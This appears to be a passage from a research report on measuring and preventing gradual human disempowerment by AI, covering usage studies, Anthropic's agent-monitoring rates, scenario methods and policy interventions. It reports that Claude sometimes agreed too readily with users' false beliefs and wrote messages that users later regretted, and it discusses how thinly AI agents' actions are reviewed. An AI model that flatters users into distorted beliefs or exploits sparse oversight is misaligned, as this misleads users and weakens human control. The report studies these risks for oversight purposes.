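Earlier data from the Index suggest how much people still contribute. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when Claude received tasks through its programming interface in November 2025, its estimated success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, where users can correct mistakes as they go, the rate stayed above 50% for tasks of up to an estimated 19 hours. As long as corrections help this much, a company has a reason to keep someone who can make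 them, so a shrinking gap between chat and the programming interface could be an early sign that implicit alignment was weakening. But people may bring easier tasks to chat, and Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded.

OpenAI's main study of this kind is *How people use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues. By July 2025 about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to 73% in a year. Roughly half of all messages asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something. Requests for advice are harder to interpret than requests to produce something, because a person who asks which of two job offers to accept has not formally delegated the decision, even if she always follows ChatGPT's advice.

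Asking people how they feel about delegating to AI may not reveal a problem. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They also reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

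### Firms and jobs

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks. The share that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording. The survey does not distinguish a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot from an insurer whose AI settles claims.

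In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many of the tasks that people use Claude to automate.

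Both findings can be true. A company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who works in a café because no software company hired her does not count as unemployed. Anthropic's hiring fits this pattern. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

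Fewer entry-level jobs could weaken oversight of AI systems later, even though losing those jobs is not itself a loss of influence over society. The people able to check these systems in ten years will mostly come from those learning the work now.

### Inside an AI company

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

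Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5, where Claude would also decide which problems to work on. This is strong evidence of rapid delegation but weaker evidence of lost influence, because people still choose the goals at AL4.

How much influence people keep at AL4 depends on what "supervises" means in practice. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes proposed measures such as the share of agents' activity that the company monitors and how long review takes. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts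 a week for further automated review, and staff receive about 50 of them.

People therefore see one flagged transcript in 2,000. This may be sensible if the rest are harmless, which staff could check by reading a random sample. If they found no serious problem in 300 transcripts, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but a rate of 1% would still mean about 1,000 serious cases a week.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) shows why careful review is getting harder. By August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, and 19 hours in the research teams. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting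 older*.

That idle time gives the company a reason to ask people for less input, and an earlier staff study found a move in that direction. According to a summary of *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, the number of human turns per task fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. Over the same months, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. People may have interrupted less because they gave better instructions or because they paid less attention, and the counts alone don't show which.

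### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring influence, because it examines how delegation affects the person who delegates. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors published it in January 2026. Their definition of situational disempowerment covers distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments, and actions that don't fit a person's own values.

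Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, pressure her into putting economic needs before wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment in this sense, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

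A transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values or what the user did next, so Sharma and his co-authors mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the potential for harm in a doctor's position, which exists even if the doctor is scrupulous, because a doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about her own health.

The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. For value judgments, a user who regularly asks whether she is a good person might be a moderate case, and a user who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance might be a severe one. The model also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: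 treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

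Moderate cases were more common, and rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Most usage data are best suited to studying technical work, where this kind of disempowerment is least common.

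The low rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the figure for distorted beliefs. The rates could instead be too low, because the first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

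Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it. The paper's summary of these cases includes the phrase "It wasn't me". Sharma and co-authors think the true rates are higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report what happened.

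Claude most often agreed too readily with false beliefs that users already held, and users asked for more agreement. It seldom invented the beliefs itself. Users also usually requested the moral verdicts and ready-made messages, so stopping AI from deceiving people would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### A rising trend and high ratings

Sharma and his co-authors looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't use ordinary conversations because Anthropic keeps those for only a limited time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Risky topics became more common, and the rate also rose within those topics.

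The researchers could not identify the cause of the rise. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have given them fewer plain mistakes to complain about. Suppose that 4 of every 100 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 50 are complaints about mistakes. If complaints fall to 25, the potentially disempowering share rises from 4% to 5.3%, although the number of such conversations is still 4.

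Users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, and also to those where they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that were not their own, probably because many of them had expressed regret. Oberman's model assumes that people who rely more on an adviser rate it more highly. These ratings are broadly consistent with that assumption, but they don't show that reliance causes approval.

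A company that trains its AI on approval might therefore encourage dependence by accident. Sharma and his co-authors tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best one. Selecting answers this way hardly changed how often they were disempowering, so this kind of training would neither cause much of the problem nor fix it.

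The paper is cautious about what this implies for gradual disempowerment. It describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural, because people excluded from society's main systems have fewer ways to act on their values at all. It adds that this could happen with or without distorted conversations. A low rate of such conversations is therefore little reason to dismiss the fear that people will be replaced, though a high rate would not confirm the thesis either.

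### What the records leave out

Conversation data may leave out people displaced by AI, such as a bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI agent. The agent's work may appear, but researchers can't tell from it what she used to influence or whether she still can. Usage data also give the most weight to the heaviest users. A city planner who asks Claude 50 questions a day leaves a long record, while software that ranks every planning application before officials read them may leave none that researchers can see. The ranking probably matters more to the city because, like control over a committee's agenda, it affects what officials consider first.

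Each company also has data only on its own customers, so someone who moves from Claude to ChatGPT seems to have stopped using AI. *Who's in Charge?* leaves out business customers, who do much of the delegating that has wider consequences. The paper includes its prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis, but comparing companies would still be difficult because different products attract different people.

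Public data on AI provide only partial evidence of human influence. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory collects national policies and reports of AI incidents. The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms in government, and US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. The register and inventories mostly describe what a system is for and who is responsible for it. They rarely record how often staff overrule it, and private companies have no general duty to publish any of this.

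The AI companies have the best records and choose what to release. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic released the workforce study while preparing to sell shares to the public. The figures may still be accurate, and some are unflattering, but outsiders can't check them or see what the company left out.

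To address this, Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to its employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It has also urged other developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. The evaluators could verify the R&D Automation Index, but they would learn little about delegation in a tax office or a bank.

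### Indicators that would come closer

The trends that Boudreaux suggested tracking in RAND's interview (overrides, time to decide and the scope of AI's authority) are good starting points, but override rates can mislead. Suppose people never reverse a correct recommendation. The override rate is then

O = e × c,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that people correct. If 10% are wrong and people correct 80% of them, the override rate is 8%. It could fall to 1.6% because the AI improved and only 2% of its recommendations are now wrong. It could also fall to 1.6% because people stopped paying attention and now correct only 16% of the errors. Mistakes that get through drop from 2% of all decisions to 0.4% in the first case and rise to 8.4% in the second.

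The second case is plausible. A Drexel University professor quoted in Inc. Russia warns that when AI works reliably for months, staff learn that checking rarely changes the result. An employer can measure c separately by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for keeping staff alert. With 100 planted errors a year and a catch rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall to 60%.

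The table adds a fourth indicator because people who catch every error may still be unable to change the policy an AI system carries out.

| Indicator | What to record | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Override rate, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Employers, with outside auditors choosing the errors |
| Review time | Minutes available for each decision, compared with the minutes a careful review takes | Employers from software logs, with labour inspectors or unions checking by survey |
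| Scope of authority | Decisions AI makes without prior approval, how many people they affect and whether anyone can reverse them | Procurement offices for governments, regulators for banks and insurers |
| Response to instructions | Time between a change of rules and a change in actual decisions, and how often the change fails | National audit offices |

Review time would be the easiest measure to start with, since software already logs when a recommendation appears and when someone approves it. The Anthropic figures show how quickly review time can become a problem. If staff need half a week to read their agents' output today, they would need the whole week if that output doubled. Staff don't always need to read everything, so the comparison should use the time needed to find most of the serious errors.

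Scope is harder to measure because there is no agreed way to count decisions. An AI that approves 10,000 small refunds may have less authority than one that chooses a single electricity supplier. The Census Bureau could begin by adding one question that asks firms whether, in the past two weeks, AI made any decisions about customers, staff or spending that nobody approved first. Many firms would not know, and the number that didn't would also be worth publishing.

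In important public bodies, auditors could also use the decisive-coalition metrics to record who can settle a decision. All of these indicators describe institutions, so they could help test whether replacing people with AI reduces human influence within an institution, but not whether such losses spread through a whole society.

Publishing the indicators could also distort them, much as Christiano feared would happen with reported crime. A manager under pressure to show a healthy override rate could tell staff to reverse trivial recommendations, and staff who knew when planted errors were coming could watch for them. Auditors would need to vary the timing and difficulty of the errors and make sure each one was corrected before it affected a real claimant or customer.

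## How can slow-moving scenarios be studied before they happen?

Even reliable indicators describe only the present. Researchers can also study possible futures, but a slow risk with many causes is hard to forecast. Forecasters can eventually check a prediction of war, but no single event would settle whether people had lost their influence. A question such as "Will humanity be gradually disempowered by 2050?" might therefore never get an answer that everyone accepts.

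Trends can also reverse, or appear to reverse. Suppose the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch is falling by 1 percentage point a year, while chance moves each year's result up or down by about 3 points. The share would still rise in about four years out of ten, and distinguishing the decline from chance would take roughly eight years of data. Until then, anyone who wanted to could cite the latest rise as a recovery.

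### Stories and diagrams

One method is to write a detailed story. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes and AI-written propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers can hijack household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation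 make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story is useful because it shows how the harms interact. The blackout does more damage because people already distrust one another and their institutions. A researcher could check that link by comparing how quickly places with high and low trust restored order after past blackouts.

However, Kasirzadeh's scenario describes a different danger from gradual disempowerment. Under gradual disempowerment, the power grid and the markets could work perfectly while people lost the ability to change how they were run. Slower recovery from power cuts would be a good warning sign for Kasirzadeh's scenario, but under gradual disempowerment a city might recover faster even as people lost influence.

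Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but most economies recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor thresholds and simulate the interactions, though she doesn't say which signs would show that a threshold was near. Resistance also does little to help in her account, as Jedlička complained, because governments respond to citizens who resist surveillance by increasing it.

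A causal pathway diagram shows the steps in a scenario without most of the detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes one for each of six risks, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human labour by AI, and the consequence is a loss of human autonomy. Along the way, people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities.

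The diagrams help show where someone could intervene. For biological weapons, developers could limit what a design tool can do. Limiting capabilities is harder for gradual loss of control, because people want capable AI for its benefits. Chin therefore concludes that much of the effort has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

This conclusion depends on which steps the diagram includes. Chin's pathway follows the economy and leads to absolute disempowerment. A generous basic income would interrupt that pathway, but people could still lose their say over what the economy produces. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario, without probabilities, and that the categories are subjective. The paper also lists the AI's competency for the same risk as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another.

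Chin's historical parallel is the flash crash of 2010, when American share indices lost almost $1 trillion. Traders had spent years automating the market before it fell within minutes. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is a better parallel for the trigger in Kasirzadeh's story than for a permanent loss of control.

### Building a grid of futures

A scenario grid combines several uncertainties, so the study depends less on one story. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, describes a full exercise in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the office's first set of scenarios, produced in 2023, staff chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and dropped the combinations that made no sense. Experts then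 voted on the remaining 13 to pick the five most varied and informative.

The 2026 edition covers six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how it affects jobs, and how far countries cooperate.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) arranges five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. The scenarios also branch. In "The Plateau", much depends on one very large training run in 2027. If the results disappoint, investment dries up, but cheap local AI spreads slowly enough for most people to adapt. If the run succeeds, another company releases a similar model openly, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Branches like these show how later outcomes depend on earlier events, which the two axes alone would not show.

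The grid below uses two uncertainties that affect human influence more directly. Automation is fast if AI can do half of today's office work by 2032, and slow if that takes until after 2045. Ownership is wide if at least 30% of AI profits reach the poorer 90% of households through shares, pensions or public funds, and narrow if less than 5% does. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but people could check whether they are met.

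| Scenario | Automation | Ownership | Life in 2040 | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company town | Fast | Narrow | Most people live on benefits, and a few companies pay most of the taxes behind them | Revenue from taxes on wages falls for two years while the ten largest corporate taxpayers' share rises |
| National dividend | Fast | Wide | Few people have jobs, but most have an income from AI | The typical household's investment income rises as fast as its wages fall |
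| Tollbooth | Slow | Narrow | People still work and can strike, but nearly every business depends on a few AI suppliers | Payments to the three largest suppliers grow faster than their customers' sales, while employment stays steady |
| Many workshops | Slow | Wide | Small firms run their own AI, and workers keep most of their leverage | The three largest suppliers lose market share, and companies hire more junior staff |

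Power concentration is the obvious danger in "Company town". Gradual disempowerment could also happen in "National dividend", even though that future would look like a success judged by incomes alone. A third axis, for whether people can still enforce their right to that income, would separate secure versions of it from insecure ones.

The four futures in the table need not be equally likely. The Government Office for Science expects faster progress to go with more concentrated control, because faster progress would probably require vast amounts of computing power and data. For example, if fast and slow automation were equally likely, and ownership were narrow in 80% of the fast futures and 50% of the slow ones, "Company town" would have a 40% chance, "National dividend" 10%, and the other two 25% each.

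### Working backwards and rehearsing

Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. In the 1990s, for example, a Dutch government programme asked how people could meet needs such as food and transport in 2040 with far less pollution, then looked for research that had to begin at once. One of its projects studied meat substitutes.

The Government Office for Science recommends the same approach for AI. Officials would describe the future they want, list the necessary steps in reverse order, and separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence. The office's published case study, however, is a stress test in which the Department of Health and Social Care took three scenarios with highly capable AI, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to see where current plans might fail.

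A backcast for human influence could start from the goal that a government elected in 2040 can change what AI does in its benefits offices within three months. Officials would need to have practised such a change by about 2037. Contracts signed in 2033 would have to permit it, so the rules for those contracts would have to exist before then. The method works well for a goal this specific, but it is harder to apply to society as a whole because researchers still don't agree on what a good future with very capable AI would look like.

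In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or executives and respond to events as the organisers reveal them. Kilian wants to use such games to prepare policymakers and national security officials for structural risks. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a related event, a full-day scenarios exercise that the Canadian think tank and the government's Privy Council Office held in spring 2025 with people from government, universities and business. The report urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but calls its findings preliminary.

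A one-day exercise suits a sudden crisis better than a process that takes decades. Organisers could adapt it by having each round represent three years and proposing ten reasonable-looking tasks for the players to delegate to AI, one per round. In the last round, they would ask the players to take the tasks back. A second group could see all ten proposals at once. If that group rejected most of them and the first group accepted most, it would suggest that people miss the danger because it arrives in small steps.

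### Questions with dates

Forecasts can be proved wrong if the questions have a deadline and a measurable outcome. The tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cited included questions about mass deaths, which are easy to count, but people could lose most of their influence without anyone dying. Researchers could use the early signs in the grid to write more relevant questions, such as "Will taxes on wages fall by at least five percentage points as a share of British government revenue between 2026 and 2032?"

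Researchers usually score such forecasts with

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster always says 20%, another always says 40%, and the events happen 20% of the time. Their average scores will be about 0.16 and 0.20. Because of luck, it would take around 64 independent questions to tell reliably which of them is better.

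A single question about disempowerment therefore can't show whose view of the future is sounder, but dozens of smaller questions could if they don't all depend on the same trend. The questions that resolve soonest will mostly be about early steps such as automation, not whether disempowerment is permanent.

### Does scenario work improve decisions?

There is little evidence that using scenarios leads to better policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios and regularly ask for them, but this shows only that officials find them useful.

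Detailed stories can distort people's judgment. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a cause for the suspension.

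Kasirzadeh's story carries the same danger. If it had six steps, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the full sequence would have about a 12% chance. Her broader hypothesis could still be true, because many other sequences could also end in collapse, but how real one story feels is a poor guide to how likely the hypothesis is.

Considering several scenarios doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The political scientist Philip Tetlock reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that experts who worked through scenarios could give the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. But Paul Schoemaker found in experiments that thinking about scenarios could make people give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which may help because most people's ranges are too narrow.

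People also tend to project the present forward in a straight line, and in experiments they badly underestimate exponential growth. The opposite mistake is to assume that when one trend moves rapidly, everything else will keep up. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, but warns that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

The way organisations choose scenarios adds another distortion. The British experts voted for variety, and the Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan and colleagues work, prioritised scenarios relevant to policymakers. Both aims are sensible, but they mean the number of published scenarios in which people lose influence doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is.

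In a better test, researchers would give scenarios to a random half of 40 policy teams and ask all 40 the same questions about what will happen by specific dates. They could compare the two halves' forecasts and later check which teams had prepared for what happened.

### What official exercises include

Several public bodies published AI scenarios in 2026 that differ widely in how they treat human influence. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities. The scenarios describe what AI can do and how much human help it needs. In the stalled scenario, AI still relies on people for detailed instructions and review, while in the accelerated one it can revise its own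 strategic goals. Implicit alignment is likely to weaken as AI needs less human help.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds scenarios from AI progress and trends in workers' skills to help companies plan strategy and investment.

*Foresight on AI* (2026), by the Canadian government's foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, comes closer to describing disempowerment, mainly in individuals' lives. In one scenario, people let AI companions make decisions for them. In another, institutions rush to use unreliable AI, and people feel powerless to correct its mistakes. A comic shows a woman with good credit whose 22 applications for a flat have all failed. The landlords' software has marked her down because her brother visits at night to look after her son. The rejection screen has an "Override" button that nobody presses.

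The Government Office for Science's "Transformation Economy" scenario comes very close to the full gradual disempowerment thesis. In it, AI systems are generally safe and do what their operators intend. Two American companies dominate the market, and half of the people AI replaces find no new job. Humans still approve major strategic decisions but override AI less and less, "gradually eroding human influence over decision-making". In the scenario's outlook to 2040, people become increasingly disempowered even if the systems remain secure.

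Human influence is not one of the six uncertainties, though, so the exercise never compares two futures that differ only in how much influence people have. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can use them to test policies. They can show what might happen if ministers did nothing, but not whether ministers would act in time or whether people could take back the decisions they had delegated.

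## Which interventions are tractable, and when must they come?

Officials can test a policy against scenarios like these only if it is specific enough. "Humans must stay in control of AI" is too vague because it doesn't specify who should do what.

### Telling an intervention from a description

An intervention needs someone who can act and a lever they can use, such as a contract, a budget or a law. It also needs a way for the action to increase human influence, and an early result visible within months or a few years. It has to survive competition, and its supporters should know how it could backfire. The table applies these requirements to the earlier idea that a newly elected government should be able to change what AI does in its benefits offices within three months.

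| Question | Answer for the benefits offices |
|---|---|
| Who would act? | The procurement office that signs the ministry's AI contracts |
| What lever would they use? | A standard clause that suppliers must accept to win the contract |
| How would it protect people's influence? | A new minister can change the AI's rules, so an election can still change who gets benefits |
| What would show early on that it works? | Within a year, one trial change of the rules reaches actual decisions on time |
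| Would it survive competition? | Probably, because claimants can't go to a rival office and the clause binds every supplier |
| How could it backfire? | A government that wants to punish its opponents could change the rules just as quickly |

A proposal that doesn't say who should act or how is a description of the problem, though it may still be useful. For example, nobody knows how fast people lose leverage as they lose work. Governments could use a good estimate to judge how soon to act, but the estimate would reduce the risk only if somebody used it.

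Longview Philanthropy set similar criteria in its 2026 funding call. It wanted targeted, ambitious proposals for work that would produce useful results in months rather than years. It wanted applicants to assume that AI will keep improving at least as fast as it does now for the rest of the decade, and to give a defensible explanation of how their work would help people understand or reduce the risk. They also had to consider whether their work could backfire, for instance by making power-seeking AI more dangerous.

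The two sets of criteria would select different projects. Longview doesn't ask directly whether a measure would survive competition, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down most limits on AI. The table's six questions don't cover ambition, so an office that planted a few errors to keep ten caseworkers alert could do well on all of them and make almost no difference to the country. Longview would also fund foundational research that doesn't yet offer a way to intervene, because it considers the field's understanding too immature to settle on a few approaches. It accepts that confident theories of change are hard to form here and expects many of the people it funds to change course.

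### Monitoring decisions and requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux draw four recommendations from their work on decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. Researchers should design evaluations that show when an AI system removes people from these groups, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see. Policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in these groups for high-stakes decisions. Organisations should track who belongs to the groups over time, and should check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. All four proposals still need trials.

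The easiest intervention to start would be tracking who can make the final decision. National audit offices already inspect ministries, so a first survey could take about a year. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

However, information helps only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. The systems scientist Donella Meadows told a story about a Dutch housing development where some homes had their electricity meter in the basement and others in the front hall. Families who walked past the meter every day used about 30% less electricity, which they could do because they controlled the switches. An audit of decisive coalitions likewise needs readers who can act on its findings. A parliament, for example, could require its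 own vote before AI systems gain the power to settle a matter without any person's agreement.

Douglas also points out that indicators have to make sense to governments that may themselves have a growing incentive to reduce human influence. A ministry that benefits from automation is a poor choice to define these indicators. An audit office that reports to parliament would be better, although it too may depend on AI for its audits.

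The proposed evaluations of new AI models pass the test less easily. Developers already check whether a model could help with a cyberattack before they release it, and Boudreaux told RAND that nobody has had an equivalent check for human agency. But a model's effect on agency depends mostly on how people deploy it. The same model that may help an official think when she uses it in a chat window could replace her if it had the authority to stop payments. Developers can test whether a model hides options or pushes users towards its own preference, but only the organisation that deploys it can report whether anyone still has the power to overrule it.

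The legislature is the obvious body to set a minimum level of human participation, but the effect depends on the law's wording. Suppose a law requires at least one person in every group that can settle a matter. A five-seat committee that decides by majority could then give two seats to AI systems. If the law instead requires people to be the majority of every such group, the committee could give AI systems only one seat, because two AI members and one person could outvote the other two people.

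Such rules are most likely to last where people can't switch to a competitor, as in courts, parliaments and tax offices. They are weakest in the armed forces, where a commander who waits for approval may lose to one who doesn't. Even if Douglas is right that such rules are hopeless in the long run, one that lasts ten years in the courts could be worth having.

The requirement could also make decisions worse. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson compares human decision-making in a world with more competent, aligned AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that officials wrongly refuse 5% of benefit claims and an AI system wrongly refuses 2%. A law that made officials decide all 100,000 claims a year would cause 3,000 more wrong refusals annually than letting the AI decide them. People could avoid most of these additional errors by setting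 the rules and hearing appeals while the AI handled routine claims.

The opposite danger is that people satisfy a requirement only on paper. Foresight Institute calls this "oversight theatre", which looks like protection but leaves nobody in charge. This may be worse than no rule, since voters and journalists would have less reason to look closely. Foresight's call also invites researchers to measure what society loses by insisting on human control. A legislature would need that measurement, and a way to detect oversight theatre, before it could set a sensible minimum level of human control.

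### Oversight of AI in government

Longview wants legislatures and courts to oversee AI agents that replace officials who could have objected or resigned, and that oversight requires records.

One of the more specific projects on Longview's list would treat officials' chat logs and records of AI agents' actions as government documents that departments must keep. Legislators can act on this because they control budgets and public-records law. Legislators outside the government also have a reason to act that ministers lack, since the records would help them hold ministers to account. An inspector could test the rule within a year by picking 50 decisions at random and trying to work out who or what made each one and on what grounds.

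This is the strongest candidate, because the mechanism already exists and nobody competes with the departments for the same claimants. It has two serious weaknesses. Defence and intelligence services, where misuse would be especially dangerous, could keep their records secret. The records would also contain much private information, which a hostile government could search to find its critics. Longview therefore wants to limit what the records may be used for and have judges control access.

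Legislatures and courts would also have far too much to read. Anthropic staff see only one flagged transcript in 2,000, and a legislative committee has fewer people and less technical knowledge. Longview suggests that legislatures and courts use AI to keep up. They should buy it from a different supplier than the departments they oversee, or one company could influence both the decisions and the audit. Longview mostly confines this work to democracies because it thinks changing how authoritarian governments use AI is much less tractable.

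### AI that represents or informs citizens

Greenblatt ranked possible measures against the intelligence curse by payoff relative to difficulty. His favourite is "mandatory interoperability", a rule or norm that would make AI companies let outsiders customise their models in depth. Many businesses could then sell versions of the same powerful model and compete over how faithfully each version serves its user. Telecommunications regulators have done something comparable by making network owners open their lines to rival services. Greenblatt thinks AI companies could earn about as much as before, which would give them less reason to resist.

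It is clear who would have to act on the proposal and how, and a law would bind every company in the country at once. Early progress would be easy to measure by counting the independent businesses that offer customised models. But somebody would still have to stop customised models from helping with biological weapons, and a company could use its terms of service to block versions it disliked. One commenter objected that customisation does nothing to stop AI companies from keeping their most advanced models for themselves. To address this, Greenblatt separately proposes pressing companies to release models more often.

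Greenblatt ranks aligned AI representatives for individuals next, followed by greater public awareness through transparency and demonstrations of what AI can do. A representative could, for example, warn people when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Awareness matters because people can bargain while they still have power, though Greenblatt suspects that AI may advance too quickly for awareness to help much.

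He gives lower priority to open-source and local AI, which he expects to be either uncompetitive or dangerous. He thinks redistribution and defending democracy are good, but that extra work on them would achieve less today. He takes the same view of using AI to write contracts, coordinate people and speed up government, where he doesn't yet see how to make progress. He would leave future AI advisers to develop the theory of how civilisations can stay aligned with people. He says the ranking applies only to readers who are already worried about the intelligence curse.

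Kulveit replied in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that he expects companies and states to have stronger representatives of their own. Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but the company still relies on human brains, so a clever opponent can win. That chance shrinks when a cheap model faces one with far more computing power.

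Companies' systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives pursue different goals. A commenter replied that representatives with shared values might coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help a little, but his best guess is that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. That may be correct, but the proposal doesn't yet specify who would bring this about or how.

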